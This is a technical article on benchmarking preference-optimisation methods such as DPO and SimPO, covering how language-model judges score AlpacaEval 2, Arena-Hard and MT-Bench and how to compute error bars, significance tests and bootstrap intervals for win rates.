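# Benchmarking preference-optimisation methods: error bars, significance tests and language-model judges

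## What is compared when preference-optimisation methods are compared

Preference optimisation is a late stage in training a language model. The model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as preferred, and the training makes preferred answers more likely. Developers use it to make a chat model's answers more helpful, more factual or less harmful. Researchers have proposed dozens of methods for this stage and usually rank them by win rate. This is the average probability, over a benchmark's prompts, that a judge prefers the trained model's answer to a fixed answer from a reference model (the baseline answer). The judge is usually another language model. The leading methods' win rates often differ by only a few percentage points, so it matters how much a score would change if somebody repeated the measurement or the training.

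### From SFT model to benchmark score

Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on example answers, which gives the SFT model (for supervised fine-tuning). To make preference pairs, they collect prompts, sample two or more answers to each, often from the SFT model itself, and have a person or another model pick the better one. Preference optimisation then trains the SFT model on the pairs. The result is a checkpoint, which is one trained model from one training run, with one random seed (the number that fixes chance events such as the order of the examples) and one setting of the hyperparameters (values the experimenter chooses, such as the learning rate). The checkpoint answers the benchmark's prompts, and the judge scores the answers.

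The older way to carry out the preference step is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers train a separate reward model to predict which answer people prefer, then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high rewards, with a penalty for drifting away from the SFT model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a shortcut, DPO. The best possible model under that penalised objective has a known formula: multiply the SFT model's probability for each answer by an exponential of its reward, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned around, the formula expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities. The rescaling factor depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one answer from the reward of another, and no separate reward model is necessary. What remains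 is a single loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here x is the prompt, y_w the preferred answer and y_l the other one. π_θ is the model in training, π_ref a frozen copy of the SFT model, and σ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The log-ratio g(y) is positive when the model in training gives answer y a higher probability than the SFT model does, and negative when it gives a lower one. E is the average over all pairs. The loss falls as the model in training raises the probability of the preferred answer, relative to the SFT model, by more than it raises that of the other answer.

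The parameter β controls how closely training keeps the model to the SFT model. At the start the two are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss on every pair is log 2, about 0.69. If training widens the gap between the two log-ratios to 10, the loss on that pair drops to 0.31 with β = 0.1, but only to 0.64 with β = 0.01. With the smaller β, the gap would have to reach 100 for the loss to drop to 0.31. A smaller β therefore leads the model to drift further from the SFT model before the loss flattens out.

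A DPO variant keeps this pipeline and changes the loss. Four of them come up constantly:

- IPO, from Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, swaps the log-sigmoid for a squared error, which steers the gap between the two log-ratios to one fixed value for every pair.
- KTO, from Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, does without pairs and learns from single answers marked desirable or undesirable.
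- SimPO, from Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, drops the reference to the SFT model, scores an answer by its average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word), and adds a margin by which the preferred answer should lead.
- ORPO also drops the reference to the SFT model, and adds to the ordinary fine-tuning loss a term that contrasts the odds of the two answers.

Each variant is proposed for a reason. The argument for IPO is that when every label on a pair points the same way, the ideal DPO solution gives the losing answer a probability of zero, whatever β is, so β fails to keep the model close to the SFT model exactly where the data look most certain. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticises IPO in turn, on the grounds that a uniform target amplifies the signal from close pairs and damps it for lopsided ones. *SLIME* (2026) proposes yet another loss, and *A Survey of Direct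 Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the work on DPO alone into four branches. These arguments don't rank the methods, and neither do the losses, which are on different scales. Even within DPO, a lower loss need not mean a higher win rate, as Zhang and Ranganath (2025) show in *Preference learning made easy*. The methods are therefore compared on benchmarks.

### The usual results table

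The SimPO paper is a good example because its main table has a form that is common in this literature, though its models and judge are long out of date. In one of its four settings, Meng and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. They sampled five answers to each training prompt, used a small ranking model to pick the best and worst as the preference pair, and trained the model separately with nine losses. Besides the methods above, these included two ranking losses (RRHF and SLiC-HF), a loss without a reference model that keeps a fine-tuning term (CPO), and DPO with a correction for length (R-DPO). Versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 judged the answers on three benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard give win rates, and MT-Bench gives a grade from 1 to 10. The length-controlled win rate is a regression estimate of what the win rate would be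 if both answers were equally long.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval 2, raw (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 26.0 | 25.3 | 22.3 | 6.9 |
| RRHF | 31.3 | 28.4 | 26.5 | 6.7 |
| SLiC-HF | 26.9 | 27.5 | 26.2 | 6.8 |
| DPO | 40.3 | 37.9 | 32.6 | 7.0 |
| IPO | 35.6 | 35.6 | 30.5 | 7.0 |
| CPO | 28.9 | 32.2 | 28.8 | 7.0 |
| KTO | 33.1 | 31.8 | 26.4 | 6.9 |
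| ORPO | 28.5 | 27.4 | 25.8 | 6.8 |
| R-DPO | 41.1 | 37.8 | 33.1 | 7.0 |
| SimPO | **44.7** | **40.5** | **33.8** | 7.0 |

The bold type follows a convention, criticised in Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), of highlighting the highest number, often without testing whether its lead could be due to chance. SimPO leads DPO by 4.4 points in the first column and by 1.2 on Arena-Hard, where R-DPO is only 0.7 behind SimPO. On MT-Bench five methods tie, and Meng and colleagues say that small differences there may be due to randomness. They also say that many variants show no advantage over plain DPO, and in the first column six of the eight alternatives score below it.

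### Three questions in one number

The claim "SimPO is better than DPO", a natural reading of the top row of such a ranking, can mean at least three things, and the evidence for them differs.

The claim that SimPO beats DPO can mean that a particular SimPO checkpoint beats a particular DPO checkpoint on the 805 prompts in AlpacaEval 2. With the checkpoints and prompts fixed, only the answers and the judge's verdicts can vary. Meng and colleagues sampled the Llama answers for AlpacaEval 2 at a temperature of 0.9, which leaves considerable randomness in the choice of each word, so a second round would have produced different answers and somewhat different scores. This variation is answer noise, and averaging the scores of several sampled answers per prompt reduces it.

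A developer wants to know whether the SimPO checkpoint would also win on new prompts similar to those 805. Miller makes this precise by treating a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population. A different draw could contain more or fewer prompts that happen to suit one checkpoint. This variation is question noise, and adding prompts reduces it, but resampling answers does not.

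The claim in the title and abstract of a methods paper is wider still, namely that one method is better than the other and that retraining both models would give the same order. But a new seed shuffles the data differently and produces a different model with a different score. Adding prompts to the benchmark does not remove this run variance, and a single checkpoint per method gives no estimate of it. The order also depends on hyperparameters, since each row of the table reports a method's best result after tuning.

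The SimPO paper has some evidence on this wider claim, from training in four settings that covered two model families and two kinds of starting point. SimPO beat DPO on the length-controlled win rate in all four, by 3.8 to 6.4 points. Four wins are stronger evidence than one, but they come from different settings, each tuned separately, so they don't show how much the score would change if training were rerun within one setting. Results from Zhang and Ranganath suggest the change could be large. When they compared a family of reinforcement-learning objectives, how well a run minimised its training loss predicted its win rate better than the choice of objective did. Their runs were not DPO variants, so the result is only a reason for caution here.

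### The statistics, with a coin

A coin tossed 100 times lands heads 55 times, a score of 55%. Another 100 tosses would probably give a slightly different score. The standard error is the standard deviation of the score over many such repetitions. For a share p of heads in n tosses, it is √(p(1−p)/n), here about 5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus about two standard errors, here 45% to 65%. About 95 of 100 intervals built this way would contain the coin's true probability of heads.

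To compute a p-value, we assume the coin is fair and calculate how often 100 tosses would give a number of heads at least as far from 50 as the one observed. For 55 heads, the p-value is about 37%, so the result is not good evidence that the coin is biased. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

Now suppose the coin is bent and lands heads 55% of the time. A test with 100 tosses will detect this only about one time in seven, a probability called the test's power. With 1,000 tosses, the power rises to nearly nine in ten. When power is low, a non-significant result is weak evidence that the coin is fair, and a significant result probably exaggerates the bend. With 100 tosses, the count must reach 61 heads for the p-value to drop below 0.05, which is six more than this coin gives on average.

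Illustrating a paired comparison requires coins that differ. A bag holds 100 of them, some so bent that they nearly always land heads and others that hardly ever do. Ann and Ben each toss every coin once, and Ann gets 60 heads and Ben 55. Treating the two totals as separate experiments gives a standard error of 7 points for the difference. But suppose the two get the same result on 85 coins, and of the other 15, Ann gets heads on ten and Ben on five. A test on the coin-by-coin differences then has a standard error of just under 4 points. Ann's lead of 5 is still within the noise, but the measurement is much more precise without any extra tosses. In a benchmark, the coins are prompts, Ann and Ben are checkpoints, and heads is a win over the baseline answer. The luck of each toss corresponds to answer noise, and the selection of coins in the bag to question noise. Run variance would enter only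 if Ann and Ben had to learn to toss again from scratch.

A table of ten models has 45 pairs to compare, and at a threshold of 0.05 about two would on average look significant even if all ten models were equally good. Some papers correct for this. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared two families of losses on models from 1.4 to 30 billion parameters, and after the correction the gap between the families was significant only at 13 billion and above.

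An appendix to the SimPO paper gives 95% intervals on Arena-Hard of 30.3 to 34.8 for DPO and 32.0 to 35.9 for SimPO. The two intervals overlap for most of their length. A paired comparison on the same 500 prompts might still show a difference between the checkpoints, but neither interval accounts for variation between training runs.

### Why a model does the judging, and what a wrong ranking costs

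Zhang and Ranganath prove that, given preference data and no further assumptions, some form of win rate is the only evaluation that respects both which answers people prefer and how often the model produces them. The proof does not specify whose preferences to use. Ideally people would judge the answers, but human comparisons are slow and expensive to gather. The SimPO paper has four blocks of results, each with ten rows scored on three benchmarks. The benchmarks have 1,385 prompts in total, so each block requires 13,850 verdicts. In 2024 Ethayarajh and colleagues described judging by GPT-4 as "now standard practice".

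The DPO paper reports an early check on replacing human judges with GPT-4, in which both compared summaries from a DPO model with summaries from a model trained by reinforcement learning. There were so few raters that only two of the paper's three comparisons had several human opinions per item. GPT-4 agreed with a human about as often as two humans agreed with each other (67% to 70% of the time against 65%), which is the usual argument for trusting a language-model judge. However, people preferred the DPO summaries 58% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred them 54% of the time when its instructions also asked which summary was more concise and 47% when they did not, so the wording of the instructions changed which method came out ahead.

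A wrong ranking wastes the effort of other groups, who implement the new loss, tune it, build on it and add it to their own tables as another baseline. It can also lead developers to choose a method that is worse at other tasks. In the Llama setting above, R-DPO scored 0.8 points higher than DPO on the length-controlled win rate, a gap that could easily be noise. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, R-DPO solved 43.9%, DPO solved 49.8%, and the SFT model solved 68.7% before any preference optimisation. A developer who chose R-DPO over DPO for its win rate would have lost about six points on GSM8K, possibly without any real gain in win rate.

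Researchers also present these methods as techniques for alignment, meaning that they bring a model's behaviour into line with human values. If the only evidence that a loss aligns models better is a gap in win rates, the claim is only as reliable as that gap. Even a real gap supports a narrower claim than "alignment" suggests. Meng and colleagues point out that their preference data mostly concern helpfulness, and that SimPO does not explicitly address safety or honesty.

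## How AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench turn answers into a score

The three benchmarks in the SimPO table give the judge different questions and calculate scores from its output differently, so the same gap in scores can mean something different in each. OpenAI has since retired the GPT-4 versions used as judges.

### AlpacaEval 2: an average of probabilities

AlpacaEval 2 takes its 805 prompts from five public datasets. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes them as representative of what people typed into a web demo of Alpaca, an early chat model from Stanford. The evaluated model writes one answer to each prompt, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the baseline answers in advance. One prompt is "What language does Argentina people speak?" Meng and colleagues found that one of their SimPO models answered it very briefly, while the baseline answer also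 explained how Argentine Spanish differs from the standard form.

GPT-4 Turbo is also the judge. According to PyPI's *AlpacaEval* page, the judge receives the two answers in random order and ranks them. The software then reads the probability the judge assigned to each possible verdict. If the judge assigned a 20% probability to the evaluated answer being better, the prompt contributes 0.2 to the score. If the two answers are identical, it contributes 0.5. The average over the 805 prompts, times 100, is the raw win rate. A regression on the same preferences then produces the length-controlled win rate.

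The random order depends only on the prompt, so two models being compared have their answers in the same position on any given prompt. A judge that favours the first answer will therefore help both models or hurt both.

The software also prints a standard error, which is the standard deviation of the 805 preferences divided by √805. It combines question noise and answer noise, since each prompt has only one answer. It applies to the raw win rate, not the length-controlled one that papers often lead with. Meng and colleagues report a standard error of 1.3 points for a DPO model with a raw win rate of 24.9%. It would have been 1.5 points with all-or-nothing verdicts, which vary more than probabilities between 0 and 1.

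### Arena-Hard: graded verdicts in both orders

Arena-Hard draws its prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, started with 200,000 of these prompts, removed duplicates, non-English prompts and longer conversations, and sorted the rest into about 4,000 topics. They used GPT-4 Turbo to check each prompt for seven qualities, such as specificity, complexity and the need for technical accuracy. For example, a request for a program that counts the faces in every frame of a video has all seven, while "Yo, what up my brother" has none. They kept prompts with at least six qualities, dropped topics whose prompts had few qualities on average, and drew two prompts from each of 250 topics.

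Arena-Hard compares each model's answers with baseline answers from GPT-4-0314, a version of GPT-4 from March 2023. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, writes its own solution and then picks one of five verdicts, from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". The judge then compares the two answers again in the opposite order, giving 1,000 verdicts per model. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page shows the results for 72 models on a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.125. These steps are consistent with spacing the five verdicts evenly and averaging the two orders. For example, a narrow win in one order and a tie in the other give 0.625.

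Li and colleagues instead calculate the official Arena-Hard score by fitting a Bradley–Terry model, which gives every model a strength β and sets the probability that model m beats baseline b to σ(β_m − β_b). Heavy losses count more than narrow ones. Because every comparison involves the same baseline, an ordinary fit reproduces each model's weighted share of wins, so an Arena-Hard "win rate" can differ a good deal from the share of comparisons won. For example, if a strong verdict counts as three ordinary ones, a model with 400 narrow wins, 400 narrow losses and 200 heavy losses wins 40% of its comparisons but scores 400/1,400, or 28.6%.

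The software estimates uncertainty with a bootstrap. It draws a new sample of the same size from the existing verdicts, with replacement, recalculates the scores, and repeats this 100 times. The 95% interval covers the middle 95 of the 100 results. The baseline model's interval has zero width because the scale fixes its score at 50. With so few rounds, the ends of an interval depend on a handful of extreme draws. *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark's original announcement, gave Claude 3 Opus a score of 60.4 with an interval of −3.3 to +2.4. The later paper gives the same score with an interval of −2.5 to +2.5.

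The width of the interval also depends on what the bootstrap resamples. Li and colleagues describe resampling comparisons in the main text but prompts in the appendix. Resampling single verdicts makes the interval too narrow because it treats the verdicts from the two answer orders as independent evidence, although both concern the same pair of answers. The judge's own randomness adds little uncertainty. When the group had GPT-4 Turbo judge the same model three times, the scores ranged from 22.75 to 23.05.

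Arena-Hard v2.0 changed most of these components. SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*, a summary of the code repository, lists 500 new hard prompts, 250 creative-writing prompts, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as judges, and an optional style adjustment. The baseline model is probably OpenAI's o3-mini, since the GitHub code change that adds v2.0 to the evaluation toolkit NeMo Skills includes settings for it. Scores from the two versions are not comparable, and the validation results from 2024 apply only to the first version.

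### MT-Bench: an average of 160 grades

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues wrote the 80 MT-Bench questions by hand, ten in each of eight categories (*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, 2023). Every question has a follow-up. For example, one question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A.

MT-Bench has no baseline answer. The judge reads the conversation, writes a short explanation and grades the latest answer from 1 to 10, considering qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth and level of detail. For maths, the judge can also see a reference solution. Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of this by having GPT-4 choose between two models' answers to ten maths questions, with each pair shown in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases without a reference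 solution, and in 3 of 20 with one.

The MT-Bench score is the mean of 160 grades, and the SimPO paper reports it without an error bar. The smallest difference the paper's table can show, 0.1, equals a total of 16 grade points across the 160 answers. The grades also depend on the judge. Zheng and colleagues expected them to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge changes, and in the SimPO paper the same SFT model gets 6.9 from GPT-4 Turbo and 8.1 from the older GPT-4.

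### Agreement with human raters

Zheng and colleagues also ran the study that did most to establish language models as judges. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers from six models, ranging from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, which had no chat training. On the first-turn answers, the GPT-4 judge and a human picked the same winner 85% of the time, compared with 81% for two humans.

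These percentages leave out every comparison in which either judge called a tie or GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers were swapped. Including them, with GPT-4's changed verdicts counted as ties, gives 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for random guessing. The exclusion removes more than a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and humans, probably those in which the answers were closest in quality. The breakdown by pair of models is more informative for comparing DPO variants. Agreement was nearly 100% for the models furthest apart in quality and about 70% for the closest.

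A judge with 70% agreement on single answers can still rank models correctly, because independent errors average out over hundreds of prompts, unlike errors that always favour the same kind of answer. The PyPI page reports results on about 650 prompts, for each of which four crowd workers compared two answers. Always picking the longer answer matched the workers' majority choice 62.2% of the time, compared with 65.3% for a GPT-4 judge with instructions from LMSYS, the group behind Chatbot Arena, and 65.7% for a single worker. Although the length rule and the LMSYS judge differed by only three points in agreement, their rankings of nine models had correlations of 0.27 and 0.98 with the human ranking. The developers caution that nine models are too few for a reliable correlation.

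### Agreement with Chatbot Arena, and separability

People who defend AlpacaEval 2 most often cite its Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena. This coefficient compares two rankings and is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Dubois and colleagues found that length control raised it from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The p-values were 0.07 for that improvement and 0.06 for the advantage over MT-Bench, both above the usual threshold of 0.05. They call Chatbot Arena a "silver standard" because its visitors may also vote for surface features over accuracy.

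Li and colleagues objected that rank correlation does not account for uncertainty. They proposed separability, the percentage of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. They also calculated confidence agreement, which scores a pair +1 if the benchmark and Chatbot Arena both separate the two models and rank them in the same order, −1 if both separate them but rank them in opposite orders, and 0 if either does not separate them. They used 20 leading models from April 2024.

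| | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | 87.4% | 83.2% | 22.6% |
| Confidence agreement | 90.9% | 82.5% | 26.6% |
| Spearman correlation | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

The abstract of the Arena-Hard paper gives a correlation of 98.6% with Chatbot Arena's ranking on hard English prompts, after both the human votes and the judge's verdicts are statistically adjusted for style.

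Twenty models form 190 pairs. Arena-Hard separated 166 of them, AlpacaEval 2 separated 158 and MT-Bench separated 43. The low figure for MT-Bench is a good reason not to read much into the decimals of its scores. The high figures for the other two are due in large part to the choice of models, whose Arena-Hard scores ranged from about 9 to 83. Intervals of plus or minus 2 points stop overlapping when the scores are about 4 points apart. If the 20 models were spaced evenly over that range, only the 19 pairs of neighbours would be too close to separate, and separability would be 90%.

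The same count is possible for preference-optimisation methods, because Meng and colleagues list Arena-Hard intervals for nine of them applied to one SFT model based on Mistral-7B. Of the 36 pairs of methods, 18 have intervals that do not overlap, a separability of 50%. Eight of those 18 pairs involve SimPO, which was well ahead of the rest in this setting. Among the other eight methods, the benchmark separated 10 of the 28 pairs.

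Separability also does not measure whether a benchmark ranks models correctly. A judge that always picked the longer answer would separate wordy models from terse ones with high confidence. *Arena-Hard* prompts are mostly technical, so a good judge has to notice errors. *JudgeBench* (2024) tests this ability on difficult pairs of answers, and GPT-4o with the Arena-Hard instructions scored 56.57% overall, not far above random guessing.

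### Why 0.98 says little about two fine-tunes

The correlation between the judge's win rates and people's depends on how widely the models differ as well as on how accurate the judge is. It falls when the models are close together, an effect statisticians call restriction of range. In the made-up example below, the judge makes the same errors on two sets of five models. Each cell shows the win rate people would give, followed by the judge's.

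| Judge's error | Five very different models | Five fine-tunes of one model |
|---|---|---|
| +3 | 10 → 13 | 40 → 43 |
| −2 | 30 → 28 | 41 → 39 |
| +2 | 50 → 52 | 42 → 44 |
| −3 | 70 → 67 | 43 → 40 |
| +1 | 90 → 91 | 44 → 45 |

The judge ranks the first set of models in the same order as people do, so the Spearman correlation is 1. In the second set, the judge ranks people's first to fifth choices first, fourth, second, fifth and third, which gives a correlation of 0.5.

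A correlation of 0.98 across 38 models leaves room for something worse. Suppose the judge and Chatbot Arena agree on the position of 30 models, and the other eight are neighbours in the ranking that the judge puts in exactly the reverse order. For n models, the Spearman formula is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The eight reversed models contribute 168 to the sum, so ρ = 1 − 1,008/54,834, which is 0.98. If those eight were DPO variants trained from one SFT model, the judge would have the entire results table upside down and the correlation would still look excellent.

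Nobody has shown that this happens, and there is a reason to doubt it. Fine-tunes of one model share many traits, and if a judge wrongly marks down a trait they all share, the error affects every score about equally and cancels out of the differences. But preference optimisation often changes the length and layout of answers, which judges and people may weigh differently. Settling the question would take human votes on the fine-tunes themselves, because the Chatbot Arena correlation comes mostly from models that differ in much more than their preference-optimisation loss.

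Meng and colleagues have one result of this kind. They applied SimPO to Gemma-2-9B-it, a small open model from Google, and its length-controlled win rate rose from 51.1% to 72.4%. Votes on Chatbot Arena moved it from 36th to 25th place, so people confirmed that the model had improved but not the size of the 21-point gain. The new model was at the top of the paper's list of leading models on AlpacaEval 2, 17 points ahead of a version of GPT-4 Turbo, but 25th on Chatbot Arena. This test also did not compare SimPO with DPO, where the gaps are much smaller.

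### When the protocol slips

Two scores under the same benchmark name may come from different procedures, and the benchmark version is the most obvious thing to check. GPT-4 won 95.3% of comparisons on the first AlpacaEval, where the baseline answers came from an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo is both baseline and judge, GPT-4's raw win rate was 23.6%. Readers can't interpret a score if the paper names the wrong baseline model.

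The official instructions also leave some room for error. In one place the PyPI page recommends the judge setting that uses probabilities, and in another it recommends a different GPT-4 Turbo setting. Third-party software adds further variants. EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit, runs AlpacaEval 2 without the length-controlled win rate and Arena-Hard without the adjustment for style. Leaving out length control can change which method comes out ahead. In the SimPO paper's experiments on Mistral-7B-Instruct, CPO beat DPO on the raw win rate (28.8% to 24.9%) but lost on the length-controlled one (23.8% to 26.8%).

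Decoding settings such as the temperature also differ. For AlpacaEval 2, Meng and colleagues used a temperature of 0.9 for their Llama models, and 0.7 and 0.5 in the two Mistral settings, where they took the values from earlier models. They chose the temperature for the Llama base model by trying five with DPO, then used it for every method, which, if anything, favours DPO. On Arena-Hard their models always output the most probable next token. Comparisons between methods within one setting are fair in this respect, but comparisons with a score copied from another paper may not be.

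Some errors arise only in the write-up. The main table of the SimPO paper gives RRHF 5.8% and CPO 6.9% on Arena-Hard in the Mistral base setting, but the appendix swaps the two numbers. R-DPO has 8.0% in the main table and 9.9% in the appendix, where the confidence interval starts at 8.4%. The text of the Arena-Hard paper mislabels MT-Bench's separability of 22.6% as its confidence agreement. The paper also lists Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct at 55.7 in the leaderboard but at 44.5 in the row with no special instructions in an experiment on answer style. The average answer lengths differ as well, 628 tokens against 606, so the answers probably came from separate runs. The 11-point difference in score is more than twice SimPO's lead over DPO in the Llama results table.

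## Error bars on a single benchmark score

The coin example gave the standard error for yes/no results. Benchmark scores need a more general formula, because a judge may also return probabilities or grades.

### The standard error of a mean

Suppose a benchmark's n prompts are independent draws from a large population in which scores have variance V. Variances of independent scores add, so the sum of the n scores has variance nV. Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides the variance by n², which leaves V/n. The standard error is the square root of that, with V estimated from the observed scores s_i and their average s̄:

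$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{V/n}, \qquad V \approx \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-\bar{s})^2$$

By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent scores roughly follows a normal curve, and 95% of a normal curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. The 95% confidence interval is therefore the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

If every prompt is either won or lost, V equals p(1 − p), where p is the win rate. V is largest at a win rate of 50%, where the standard error is 0.5/√n.

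| Yes/no prompts | Benchmark of this size | Standard error at 50% (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 805 | AlpacaEval 2 | 1.8 | ±3.5 |
| 500 | Arena-Hard | 2.2 | ±4.4 |
| 80 | MT-Bench | 5.6 | ±11 |
| 10 | one MT-Bench category | 15.8 | ±31 |

Halving the width of an interval requires four times as many prompts, and an interval of ±1 point would require about 9,600. These figures are only a rough guide, because none of the three benchmarks gives yes/no scores. Miller found that the report on Meta's Llama 3 models used the yes/no formula even for scores that can take fractional values, which tends to make the intervals too wide.

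### Why AlpacaEval 2 prints smaller errors

Meng and colleagues report a raw win rate of 34.8% for a SimPO model based on Mistral-7B-Instruct, with a standard error of 1.4 points, whereas the yes/no formula gives 1.7. For the first AlpacaEval, the leaderboard on the project's GitHub page lists Vicuna-13B, an early open chat model, with a win rate of 70.4% and a standard error of 1.6 points, which matches the formula.

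The difference is that the AlpacaEval 2 score for a prompt is the judge's probability s that the evaluated answer is better. Imagine that the judge instead tossed a coin with that probability and reported only the winner. The toss would add a variance of s(1 − s) on that prompt, and over all prompts

$$p(1-p) = \text{Var}(s) + \mathbb{E}[s(1-s)].$$

The left side is the variance of yes/no verdicts. Recording the judge's probability instead removes the last term, the random noise from turning a probability into a verdict, and leaves only Var(s). For the SimPO model, the last term is about 0.07 out of 0.23, or 30% of the variance. Recording probabilities improves precision only when the judge is undecided. If the judge always gave probabilities of 0 or 1, the error would be the same as with yes/no verdicts.

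The printed error therefore depends on the win rate and on how decisive the judge is, and does not measure how stable a training method is. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a lower error for its own method, UIDPO, than for SimPO (1.50 against 1.54) and takes this as a sign of "more stable performance". But the lowest error among the 40 models in the SimPO paper, 0.7, belongs to an SFT model, and it is that low because the model wins only 4.6% of the time.

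### Question noise and answer noise

The equation above is a case of the law of total variance, which Miller also uses to separate question noise from answer noise. Let x_i be the average score a model would get on prompt i if it answered that prompt many times, and σ_i² the variance of its scores around that average. With K answers per prompt, the variance of the benchmark score is

$$\text{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\text{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{K}\Big).$$

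Var(x) is question noise and the second term is answer noise. Averaging several answers per prompt reduces only answer noise, while adding prompts reduces both.

Miller works through an example with yes/no scores in which each prompt's probability of success is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Question noise is then 1/12 and answer noise is 1/6. On 805 prompts, these values give the following errors.

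| Answers per prompt | Variance left | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.8 | ±3.5 |
| 2 | 67% | 1.4 | ±2.8 |
| 4 | 50% | 1.2 | ±2.4 |
| 6 | 44% | 1.2 | ±2.3 |
| unlimited | 33% | 1.0 | ±2.0 |

The correct calculation first averages the four scores for each prompt, then applies the standard error formula to the 805 averages. Treating all 3,220 scores as independent would give a standard error of 0.9, which is smaller than the true standard error would be even with unlimited answers per prompt.

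Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get rid of answer noise. In the same example, with questions that take a one-word true-or-false answer, a temperature of zero makes the model always give its more probable answer. Every question then has a success rate of 0 or 1, and question noise rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The total noise is unchanged, but averaging repeated answers to each question can no longer reduce any of it. Lowering the temperature can also shift the score itself. If success rates are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the average rises from 67% to 75%. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* also lists small variations introduced by hardware as a source of randomness, so in practice a model is not perfectly repeatable even at temperature zero.

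### How large the two parts are in practice

Miller based the split on an assumed range of difficulty. Wang (2025) measured the split on real benchmarks in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (since revised). Wang collected question-by-question results for many models and computed the noise in the score difference for every pair of models on the same benchmark, more than 100,000 pairs in all. The benchmarks included SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software repair tasks, with one answer per model to each task, and MATH500, which has 500 maths problems, with about 1,000 answers per model to each problem. The published charts leave out pairs whose scores are more than five standard errors apart, because it is clear which of those models is better.

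Wang finds that each benchmark has a predictable level of total noise. With one answer per question, the standard error of the difference between two models is close to √(p(1 − p)/n), the standard error of a single model's score. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 1.4 times as large.

Second, answer noise usually exceeds question noise in these differences. On MATH500, the standard error from questions was typically less than half that from answers. For two training runs that started from the same checkpoint and were evaluated on SWE-bench Verified, it was about a sixth. In that case, averaging 36 answers per question would cut the total error of the difference to roughly a quarter.

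Both findings follow if success rates on individual questions have a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, in which models nearly always solve some questions and nearly always fail others. Half of a single model's variance, p(1 − p), then comes from question noise and half from answer noise. If the same questions are hard for two models, subtracting one score from the other cancels the question noise. Their answer noise adds up because they answer independently, so the variance of the difference is also p(1 − p).

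The balance between answer noise and question noise depends on the temperature, as expected from Miller's argument. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, answer noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and question noise was larger at 0.2, while the total hardly changed. Wang also reports exceptions, such as multiple-choice tests on which models score close to random guessing.

All of Wang's benchmarks have right and wrong answers, so the findings may not carry over to win rates from a judge. There is some reason to expect that they do for preference optimisation, because checkpoints trained from one SFT model should do badly on much the same prompts. To check, an experimenter could sample several answers per prompt and measure how much the scores vary within prompts. The variance of the prompt averages overstates question noise, because with K answers per prompt it still includes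 1/K of the answer noise, which has to be subtracted. Without this correction, Wang's estimate of question noise in the differences on MATH500 was off by about 70% with five answers per problem, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

### The bootstrap

The formula for the standard error applies to plain averages. The bootstrap, which Arena-Hard uses for its intervals, also works for more complicated scores. On AlpacaEval 2, each round would draw 805 prompts with replacement and calculate the score on them. Some prompts would appear more than once, and about 37% would not appear at all. The middle 95% of these scores form the interval. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026), which describes software for evaluating models, gives 1,000 rounds as an example, ten times as many as Arena-Hard uses.

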